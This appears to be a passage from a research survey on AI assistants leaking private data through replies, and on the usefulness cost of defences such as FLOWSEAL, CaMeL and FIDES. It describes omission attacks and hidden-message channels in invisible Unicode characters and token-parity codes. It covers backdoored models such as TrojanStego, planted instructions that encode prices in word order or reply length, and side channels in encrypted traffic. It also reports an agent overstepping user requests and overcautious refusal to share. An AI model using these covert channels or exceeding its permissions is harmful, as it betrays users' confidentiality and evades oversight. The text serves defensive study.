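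The table shows the share of private items that leaked across 105 scenarios, each run three times. In the forged-consent attack, the attacker poses as the data's owner and gives permission.

| Defence | Forged consent | Omission attack |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, first prompt | 3.4% | 54.7% |
| SPR, second prompt | 1.9% | 75.6% |
| SPR, third prompt | 1.2% | 69.7% |
| PrivacyLens, a prompt about privacy norms | 14.3% | 67.7% |
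| FAN-LCF, a model that screens outgoing text | 19.2% | 54.2% |
| FLOWSEAL | 0.0% | 2.3% |

The later SPR prompts resisted forged consent better than the first but leaked more under the omission attack. SPR had improved them against attacks it had already encountered, none of which worked by omission.

Shim and colleagues' own defence, FLOWSEAL, labels each private record with its owner, using sources such as email headers and document permissions. Ordinary code then intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It allows writes to people the owner trusts, blocks writes to people on a blacklist, and sends the rest to a checker. This is a separate call to a language model, which receives the protected records and the proposed text but not the conversation. The checker has to block text that confirms or denies a record as well as text that repeats one, so it can catch a revealing omission.

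Shim and colleagues proved that private data can't reach an unauthorised person unless the checker makes a mistake. That is a large exception. Fixed rules ensure that the check takes place, but the checker is a model, and the assistant's usefulness depends on its judgement. The researchers showed this by replacing the checker during a related attack, in which the attacker asks the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document. With a rule that blocked all writes to unknown people, much as reader sets would, 1.3% of items leaked, but the assistant completed none of its legitimate tasks. With a rule that allowed all such writes, 24.9% leaked. The real checker let through 0.5%, and the assistant completed 72.4% of the tasks.

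FLOWSEAL is also overcautious. In a test where the owner would have agreed to share the records, the assistant shared only 32.7% of them under FLOWSEAL, compared with 61% to 86% under four of the other defences. The assistant often failed to ask the owner for consent.

In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the omission attack leaked 34.7% of items when the defense was PrivacyChecker, which uses a model to give advice that the assistant can ignore. Nothing leaked when the defense was FLOWSEAL. The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3.2, and newer models may be better at spotting the attack. Shim and colleagues did not test planted instructions, and they expect that an attacker could split one fact across several writes that each look harmless to the checker.

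### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible characters, some of which control how neighbouring letters join or where a line may break. A model can encode private data in such characters and place them inside an ordinary sentence, so that the user sees only the sentence. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rehberger used this method in 2024 to extract personal data from Microsoft's Copilot.

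Anyone who gets a digital copy of the reply can receive the data hidden in its invisible characters, for instance if the user forwards the reply or pastes it into a public page. The characters usually survive copying, but not printing or a screenshot. To read the data, the receiver needs a program that displays character numbers and has to know the code, but doesn't need access to the model. An outsider could supply the code in a planted email. The amount of data has no obvious limit, since a thousand invisible characters take up no more space on the screen than one.

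Software can remove invisible characters from a reply before anyone receives it. In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested a sanitiser that deletes every character in Unicode's formatting category. They hid an eight-bit message in each of 104 replies, using one invisible character for 0 and another for 1, and the sanitiser destroyed all 104 messages. A company would have to run the sanitiser on the server, before the reply reaches any app or log, because a user can copy text from any of them.

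Deleting the whole category can damage legitimate text. Persian spelling uses one of these characters to keep letters apart, and many emoji use another to combine several symbols into one picture. Dimgba and Williams therefore advise testing such rules on multilingual text first. Deleting the category also misses other invisible characters, such as variation selectors, which choose between versions of a symbol. A safer filter would list the characters it permits and the places where each may appear.

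### A code in the wording

A message hidden in the choice of words survives any filter for strange characters. Meier and colleagues demonstrated this with TrojanStego, a method for training a model to leak whatever secret appears in its prompt. In their scenario, the attacker publishes the tampered model as a useful tool for summarising documents or answering email. A company downloads it and runs it on private files. The attacker then recovers the secrets from the company's published reports or from its reply to a friendly email.

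Every token in the model's vocabulary has a number. In this code, the model picks an odd-numbered token to send a 1 and an even-numbered token to send a 0. Since several words usually fit at any point in a sentence, the model can often follow the code and still write fluently. A reply of 32 tokens, roughly 25 words, can carry a 32-bit secret, which in these tests was a string of four letters.

A tampered version of Llama 8B, a small downloadable model, passed on the complete secret in 87.4% of replies when the prompt was of a kind used in training. A tampered Ministral 8B did so in 78.0% of replies, or 97% of the time when the attacker could compare three replies containing the same secret. With new prompts, the rates for single replies fell to 56.1% for Llama and 59.7% for Ministral. But a partly garbled secret can still be valuable, and Llama got 97.1% of the individual bits right even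 with new prompts.

The attack was more fragile in other ways. The secret normally followed a label such as "Key:". Surrounding it with a long text reduced the share of correct bits from 96% to 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. When people knew that some replies might have been tampered with, they classified single replies correctly about 80% of the time, often because of odd spelling or capital letters. Further training on about 1,500 ordinary examples cut the share of correct bits to 65%, and 7,000 examples removed the behaviour entirely. A company that retrains a downloaded model for its own purposes might therefore disable the code without knowing it was there.

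The receiver needs the exact wording of the answer and must have tampered with the model beforehand. Someone who can only send the victim an email would need a simpler code. For example, a planted instruction could tell the assistant to list five suppliers in an order that encodes the highest price the purchasing manager would pay. Five names can be listed in 120 orders, which can encode almost seven bits, and even one bit may be enough to do harm. A supplier who knew the code could read it if the manager forwarded the summary. These experiments did not test such codes.

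### Finding a tampered model

The odd-and-even code is easy to break once someone suspects it. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) designed one that is harder to break. It cuts the space of token embeddings in two at an angle that only the attacker knows. Related words tend to fall on the same side, which makes the code easier for a model to learn. In one comparison using a lighter form of training, the new code raised the share of secrets leaked in full from 24% to 43% for Ministral 8B and from 17% to 30% for Llama 8B.

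Comparing a model's output with that of the original model may not reveal tampering. Any retraining changes a model's output, and Westphal and colleagues proved that a hidden code can require a smaller change than ordinary retraining causes. They instead trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the secret from the model's internal activations while it wrote about something else.

In most of the tampered models, probes on the final layer read 95% to 100% of the hidden bits correctly, compared with about 60% in untouched models, presumably because choosing unrelated words doesn't require an untouched model to keep the secret active. Those probes required knowledge of the code. A second type, which tried to recover the secret without it, also found a stronger trace in most tampered models. The traces remained when a quarter of the training data was ordinary instructions, which an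 attacker might include to keep the model useful.

This method suits companies that run downloadable models, because customers of a hosted model can't see its activations. To train the probes, the defender also has to guess what kind of secret the model might be leaking. Westphal and colleagues warn that attackers may learn to train models that evade the probes.

### Rewriting the reply

A company can also disrupt a code by having a second model rephrase each reply, which doesn't require looking inside the first model. Dimgba and Williams tested this on two codes, each hidden in the same 104 replies. The synonym code chooses between words with similar meanings and carried one to four bits per reply. The rank code chooses among the eight most likely tokens at each step and carries one bit per token.

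To read the synonym code, the receiver needs only the text, a shared list of word pairs and the positions that carry bits. Reading the rank code requires a copy of the model that wrote the reply, the user's prompt and several settings. The sender of the rank code needs the model's internal probabilities, which implies control of the software that runs the model.

Rephrasing every reply takes a lot of compute and changes clean replies unnecessarily, so Dimgba and Williams also tried using a detector to select which replies to rephrase. It combines 17 measurements, most of them based on how well two other models can predict the text. They tested a sensitive setting and a cautious one, which was meant to wrongly flag about 1% of clean replies. A separate scanner always sent replies containing invisible characters to the sanitiser.

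| Out of 104 replies of each kind | Every reply treated | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank messages destroyed | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages destroyed | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible messages destroyed | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean replies altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The cautious detector sent only one of the 104 synonym messages to be rewritten, so rewriting was almost useless against them, and a better rewriter wouldn't have helped. The sensitive detector caught about two-thirds of the synonym messages but altered 35 of the 104 clean replies. If one reply in 10,000 contained a synonym message, that setting would alter almost 5,000 clean replies for each message it destroyed. A company worried enough to use it might do better to rewrite every reply.

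The damage to clean replies is hard to judge. A model rated rewritten replies as about 0.96 similar to the originals on average, where 1 means identical. That score can't show whether a date or a price has changed, and one wrong figure could matter more to the purchasing manager than any hidden message. No person checked the results.

Dimgba and Williams then let a simulated attacker react to failure over four rounds, using 48 of the replies. An attacker who kept the same code got a total of 10 bits through in each round. One who could switch between the rank and synonym codes got 19 or 20 through in each round after the first. All the successes came from synonyms. The gain came from only six or seven of the 48 replies and was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Randomising the rewriter brought no clear benefit.

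The study counted a message as destroyed unless the receiver could recover all of it, so some information may have survived. Rewriting is meant to preserve meaning, so it would probably also preserve a code based on meaning, such as which facts a summary includes. The omission attack uses this kind of code, so rephrasing the corrected list wouldn't hide which entries remained.

Another check is to run the model again with the same prompt and random seed and look for words in the original answer that it was unlikely to choose. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) found that this could limit hidden data to less than 0.5% of what an attacker could otherwise send. The method detects a tampered server but not a tampered model like TrojanStego, because the second run would contain the same hidden data.

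### The pattern of encrypted traffic

Someone who never sees the text of an answer may still be able to guess its topic from the size and timing of the encrypted data. Most chat services stream a reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the content of each piece but not its size or when it was sent. An internet provider, a government, another person on the same Wi-Fi network or anyone else who can watch the connection can see both without access to the assistant or the account.

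An early version of the attack estimated the length of each token from the size of the encrypted packets, then used a language model to guess sentences that matched those lengths. It reconstructed 27% of replies and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Providers can hinder the attack by sending several tokens together, which hides the length of each one.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) found that the overall pattern of the encrypted traffic still reveals the topic. They wrote 100 versions of one sensitive question, whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the encrypted traffic and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations, then tested them on versions of the question that the classifiers hadn't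 seen.

Each classifier's score is its precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are about the topic, averaged over looser and stricter settings. Guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Scores were lower for Google's and Amazon's models, between 71% and 84%.

A real eavesdropper would be looking for a rare topic among many others. McDonald and Bar Or estimated that if one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an eavesdropper on the same 17 models could find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms.

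The data are too limited to support that estimate. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could be about one in 3,900. At that rate, an eavesdropper would get about 13 false alarms for every correct one. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that the estimate is uncertain. They also point out that an eavesdropper could collect more training data or watch the same user over many conversations, both of which should improve accuracy.

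Other studies suggest the problem is general. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sorted encrypted conversations into six types of request, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. They ran open models on their own server and used only 60 different prompts, so this accuracy may not carry over to commercial services.

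A related attack can expose more than the topic. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study of speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead and then checking the guesses. Correct guesses make the text arrive in larger bursts. The researchers used these bursts to tell which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, and succeeded more than 75% of the time when the model's output was fairly predictable. They also extracted confidential text, at more than 25 tokens per second, from a data store that one such system used for its guesses.

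### Hiding the pattern

McDonald and Bar Or tested three fixes on GPT-4o mini, which was among the hardest models to protect.

| Fix | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text of varying length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models tested. Fake packets keep the reply fast but typically double or triple the traffic.

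OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text, and Mistral does something similar. Some other providers declined to make changes or never answered. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account, concludes that the attack is no longer a practical risk for models on the company's Azure service.

Even with a score of 92.9%, Microsoft's conclusion is reasonable for an eavesdropper searching a large population, because conversations on rare topics are much harder to find than the score suggests. One model without the fix scored 93.4%. In the projection for that model, an eavesdropper could find one in twenty of the target conversations without false alarms, but trying to find one in ten would make about 98% of the alarms false. The conclusion is less reasonable for an eavesdropper who already suspects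 a particular user.

A provider could remove most of the pattern by sending packets of one size at a constant rate, a form of Lampson's masking. This uses more bandwidth and delays the text. Sending the whole reply at once is simpler, and Microsoft advises worried users to choose services that offer this. The total length would still be visible unless the provider padded it. An attacker who had planted an email and could also watch the network could exploit this by telling the assistant to write a long summary if the manager would pay more and a short one otherwise.

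### Which leaks an outsider could use

Of the four ways an answer can leak, giving it to the wrong reader is the most practical for an attacker, who only has to hold a conversation. In the main tests, the omission attack got more than half of the private items past each of the five defences that relied on a model's judgement. Only assistants that answer outsiders or colleagues with different permissions are at risk, so a company can avoid the problem by letting each assistant answer only its owner.

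An answer can also leak data through invisible characters. The attacker has to get the model to follow a planted instruction and then obtain a digital copy of the reply. Recent models refuse most such instructions, and a simple filter removes the characters. Without a filter, though, a single forwarded reply could contain entire hidden emails.

Traffic analysis ranks third. It worked on commercial models without any mistake by the user or the assistant, but it usually reveals only a topic. The eavesdropper must be able to see the network traffic and needs a classifier trained for that model, so the method suits a government or an internet provider better than a supplier who wants to know a price. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used Whisper Leak outside research.

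A code hidden in the wording is the least practical method, at least in the forms researchers have tested. TrojanStego can pass on a password, but the victim has to install the attacker's model, give it the secret and release its text almost unchanged. An outsider has little chance of arranging this at a company that uses a major developer's hosted model. The risk is greater for a company that downloads a specialised model from a stranger and uses it to answer email.

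## What do strict rules cost in usefulness?

A company could prevent most of these leaks by giving the assistant no web access and showing its replies as plain text to only one reader, though few people would want such an assistant. Researchers have measured how much some less drastic rules reduce usefulness, but mostly for agents that take actions, and mostly on the AgentDojo benchmark.

### What AgentDojo measures

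AgentDojo tests agents on 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, in simulated office, chat, travel and banking programs. Researchers run each task normally, then again with instructions planted in the data that the agent's tools return. The usefulness score is the share of tasks the agent completes. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

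These scores are weak evidence about leaks through replies, because the attacker's goals are mostly tool actions and AgentDojo has no chat window that displays a reply's images and links. If an agent wrote a password into an image address, no server would receive it. A client could also probably remove every image and link from replies without lowering its usefulness score on AgentDojo, although its users would notice the difference.

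### Tasks lost and tokens spent

CaMeL, which fixes its plan before reading any outside text, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues, who report these figures, add that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. At a fixed price per token, each task would cost nearly three times as much.

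The loss is larger with weaker models. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) re-tested CaMeL on five small or fast models. With CaMeL, the models completed 26% to 53% of tasks, compared with 63% to 90% without a defense. The researchers left out the office tasks, which are the closest to a mail assistant's work, because in about half of those cases the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

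| Defence and date of test | Model | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, 2025 | o3 | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL, 2026, no office tasks | GPT-5.4 mini | 77% | 53% |
| CaMeL, 2026, no office tasks | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90% | 39% |
| FIDES, 2025 | GPT-4o | 84% | 50% |
| SPA's label checks, August 2026 | GPT-5.4 nano | 53% | 29% |
| Progent, 2026, no office tasks | GPT-5.4 mini | 77% | 74% |
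| Progent, June 2026, part of AgentDojo | Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 27% |

The first and last rows come from runs with attacks, and the others from runs without attacks. In the last row, Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. RTBAS had the smallest reported loss, at about 2%, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

The FIDES row averages the four groups of tasks equally. Most of the loss came from hiding untrusted data in variables, which cut the average from 84% to 61% before any label check. Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o often confused the variables' names. (In their introduction, they report a loss of only 6.3% from hiding data, which doesn't match their GPT-4o results.) OpenAI's o1, a better model built for step-by-step reasoning, handled the variables better. With the checks on, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks using o1 and 41% using GPT-4o.

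SPA loses usefulness for a different reason, which is that its label checks reject many plans. About 81% of its plans ran without the checks. With them, about 37% ran, and the software rejected about 53% for breaking a label rule. Stopping the few attacks that advance planning had missed lowered usefulness by 24 percentage points. On the version of the benchmark with several requests in a row, the checks cut usefulness from 62.5% to 35.3%. The 53% usefulness score in the table is for SPA with its checks off. SPA still plans in advance in that setting, so the score isn't that of an ordinary agent.

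Girrens and Wang attribute most of the rejections to the integrity rule on untrusted data. An assistant that only replies takes no consequential actions, so it mainly needs the confidentiality rule. A result from Costa and colleagues suggests that this rule alone blocks little useful work. They added label checks to a basic agent with no hidden variables. Its score fell from 93% to 20% on chat tasks, but it did not fall on travel tasks, where it went from 70% to 73%, because many travel tools had to satisfy only the confidentiality rule and no task broke it. This is encouraging for a mail assistant, but the test was easy. The rule would block more work in an office where people constantly combine files that have different readers.

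Defences based on detection also reduce usefulness. In Ma and colleagues' tests, PIGuard, a classifier that deletes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them, cut GPT-4o mini's score from 67% to 44%. It blocked all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but the attack success rate rose to 28% after Ma and colleagues had a language model rewrite the planted text over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. With CaMeL, GPT-4o mini completed 26% of tasks, and no attack succeeded.

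### A harder re-test

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that AgentDojo understates how much usefulness strict defences sacrifice. By their count, only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing a tool's result. Its data also rarely contains instructions that the agent should follow, so a defence can ignore every instruction there without lowering its score.

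AgentDyn, published in February 2026, has 60 tasks involving shopping, code projects and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice to log in before paying. Tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as in AgentDojo. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed when there was no attack.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent |
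|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 0% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 0% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 0% | 3% |

CaMeL also had an attack success rate of zero, but it did little or no useful work. Li and colleagues blame its fixed plan, which can't include steps that become necessary only later. Progent can update its rules as it goes, but its rule-writing model made mistakes with AgentDyn's larger set of tools. These accumulated over long tasks until Progent was blocking almost everything useful.

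The zeros exaggerate how much usefulness CaMeL loses in ordinary use. Li and colleagues chose only the kind of task CaMeL handles worst, and they told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, although CaMeL relies on confirmation for unusual cases. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because they would first have needed extensive rules for each group of tasks. Missing rules may therefore explain part of the result.

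Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist planted instructions, completed 55% of AgentDyn's tasks. But AgentDyn's simple, fixed attack succeeded against it 9% of the time, and adaptive attacks had earlier succeeded far more often.

AgentDyn is less relevant to the purchasing manager's summary, because the steps in that task don't depend on what the emails contain. The assistant has to find the supplier's emails, read them, summarise them and display the result.

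### When outside text decides what happens next

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of steps depends on data the agent has not read yet. It does in 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in 44% of banking tasks and 43% of chat tasks. The total is about 20 tasks, compared with six in Li and colleagues' count, presumably because the two groups used different criteria.

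CaMeL's losses follow the same pattern, at least with the more capable models. In Ma and colleagues' re-test, CaMeL did not lower the share of travel tasks that GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed. Both models completed 95% of chat tasks without a defense, but CaMeL reduced that to 43% for GPT-5.4 mini and 24% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Suppose the purchasing manager tells the assistant to add suppliers' proposed meetings to the calendar. The assistant then has to use a supplier's email to decide whether to add a meeting, and it takes the date and guests from the same email. A rule against all untrusted influence would block the task, while a looser rule would let any stranger write in the manager's calendar. FIDES can reduce the decision to a yes or no, but the details still come from the stranger. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for defences of this kind,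 since there is no general account of which tasks like this a developer can secure.

Attacks also succeed more often when the user lets outside text decide more of what the agent does. Ma and colleagues measured this on undefended GPT-4o mini with AgentDojo's standard attack. The attack succeeded in 43% of cases when the user had specified the whole action, and in 64% when the agent had to look up a detail, such as the amount of a bill. When the user told the agent to do whatever a web page or file said, the rate was 88%, although only four tasks were of this type. Progent kept the rate at about 10% or below for all three types. But for many of the most open-ended tasks, it allowed only tools that read data, so the agent was safe partly because it couldn't complete them.

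### Does asking the user work?

The usual answer is to let a person approve the doubtful step. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, by researchers who include several of FIDES's designers, argues that most comparisons overlook this. They test the defended agent with nobody available to approve a blocked action. They then compare it with an undefended agent that would, in real use, need a person to check its risky actions. A fairer measure would count the approvals:

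TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* approvals) / (all tasks).

At *k* = 0, the agent works alone. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5, or about a third, without reducing the number of tasks completed. PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that takes the label rules into account when planning, cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to approve a piece of data once instead of approving every action based on it. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten chores, the user can approve the email and let the agent do all ten. This saves nine prompts, but if an attacker has slipped an eleventh chore into the list and the user doesn't notice, approving the email authorises that too. The researchers ran these tests without attacks and assumed that a user would approve each blocked step in a successful task, so their results measure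 how often an agent has to ask but not how well users judge the requests.

People often approve an assistant's requests when they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software experience supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. When people approved each action separately, about 40% of the excessive actions went through. Another group first set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and about 60% of the excessive actions went through, nearly all with the user's approval.

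The second group saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, yet blocked less, so tiredness from constant prompts can't be the whole explanation. The agent in this study overreached without planted instructions. An attacker who can make a request look routine might be blocked even less often.

Evidence that people grow careless over time comes mainly from user reports. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with file-handling agents. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. People file such reports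 when something has gone wrong, so the numbers don't show how often approval fails.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that requests approval five times with one that requests it hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one without reading it, so the guard with more requests produces the worse outcome. This result comes from a model of human attention, not a study of people. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, identify approval fatigue as a core weakness. The same report notes that experienced users of Anthropic's agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may have changed how they supervise rather than given up on it.

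A careful reader can also lack the facts needed to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may look harmless in a prompt because the danger lies in the steps around it. Someone reading a warning page, for example, would not see that a link stands for one digit of a login code, because the address looks ordinary.

For replies, this evidence favours rules that work without asking the user. A client can remove an outside image without asking, and the user loses only a picture. It can ask only in the rare cases where the prompt can show exactly what data would be sent and to whom.

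### Five everyday tasks

None of these studies measured how much less useful a mail assistant becomes when its client blocks images or restricts links, so the table below applies four rules to five common tasks. The image rule removes pictures hosted on outside servers, and the link rule removes any link whose address the assistant composed itself. Reader labels allow text to be sent only to people who may read every source used to write it. The fourth rule removes live web access. Each cell shows what the rule would forbid in that task.

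| Task | Image blocking | Link limits | Reader labels | No web access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising an inbox | Product photos and other outside pictures | New links; links copied from emails still work | Nothing, if only the owner reads the summary | Checking a price or claim online |
| Answering with web citations | Pictures from the cited pages | Little, because a search supplied the addresses | Web searches that draw on private files | The whole task, unless stored pages are enough |
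| Showing a web image | The whole task | New addresses for the picture | Loading a picture chosen after reading private data | The whole task, unless a stored copy exists |
| Drafting a reply to an outsider | Outside pictures in the draft | New links, such as a booking form already filled in | Sending a draft based on files closed to the recipient (partly measured) | Adding current facts, such as today's price |
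| Posting a summary to a shared channel | Charts hosted outside the company | New links | Posting anything based on a source that one member may not read (partly measured) | Adding current facts |

The two entries marked "partly measured" rest on tests of something slightly different, and all the others are reasoned from the rules. For replies to outsiders, the closest evidence is Shim and colleagues' test of FLOWSEAL. A total block on writing to unknown people made the assistant useless, while FLOWSEAL's case-by-case check kept its score close to the 75.9% achieved under the best of the other defences. The assistant's usefulness under strict reader labels would fall between the two, depending on how many files it had read before writing.

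The closest evidence for the shared channel is the drop in FIDES's score on chat tasks from 93% to 48%. Reader labels account for only part of that drop, because the integrity rule and GPT-4o's trouble with variables also lowered the score.

The same rule can barely affect one task and make the assistant useless for another. Blocking outside images matters little to someone who wants a summary of the week's mail, but it prevents a user from seeing a product photograph they asked for. Reader labels don't affect a private summary, but they interfere when the user wants to share it. A company could therefore choose rules by task, but it would need to know how often its staff do each one, and the benchmarks don't provide that information.

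The table also leaves out partial solutions. A client could show pictures that it had copied before the assistant read anything private. An assistant could draft a reply from the outsider's email alone and let the user add the private facts. Both would recover some of what the rules forbid, but they would require extra storage or extra work from the user.

### A test that would settle the dispute

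People who favour strict rules and people who find them impractical often rely on different evidence. Accounts of attacks show what leaked, but not how much less useful a fix would make the assistant. AgentDojo and AgentDyn measure that loss of usefulness but leave out leaks through the reply. A better benchmark would measure both leaks and usefulness in the same runs, against an attacker who adapts to each defence.

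Shim and colleagues come closest. They state the aim as an optimisation problem. If *O* is everything the assistant writes and *R* is the set of private records, the best defence minimises

Disc(*O*, *R*), subject to Util(*O*) ≥ γ,

where Disc measures disclosure, Util measures how well the assistant does legitimate tasks, and γ is the lowest acceptable usefulness. The condition rules out a defence that prevents leaks by blocking everything. Across their tests, FLOWSEAL leaked between 0% and 3.3% of private items. But they count items, not bits, so a login code and a yes-or-no fact can count the same. They also exclude planted instructions.

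AutoDojo has an adaptive attacker and a usefulness score, but its attacks try to trigger actions. Ma and colleagues say their method can be applied to any goal that an attacker can express as text in a tool's output, so someone could use it to try to leak a random code through a reply. None of these benchmarks yet measures both usefulness and the number of bits leaked through replies under adaptive attacks.

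To build a test that measures both leakage and usefulness, researchers would need to run the assistant in a real chat client and count the bits an attacker could recover from network requests and from any text that reaches an outsider. The usefulness score would have to depend on what the user receives, including working links and the right pictures, so that a client that removed them would score lower. Human participants would have to answer the approval prompts, because a simulated user who always makes the right choice would make every approval system look safe.

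Each defence would be measured by the share of tasks completed and the number of bits leaked per conversation. Suppose an assistant completed 90% of tasks and leaked up to four bits under one defence, but completed 70% and leaked none under another. The first defence might suit a mailbox whose main secrets are login codes, but not one in which revealing a single yes-or-no answer could do harm.
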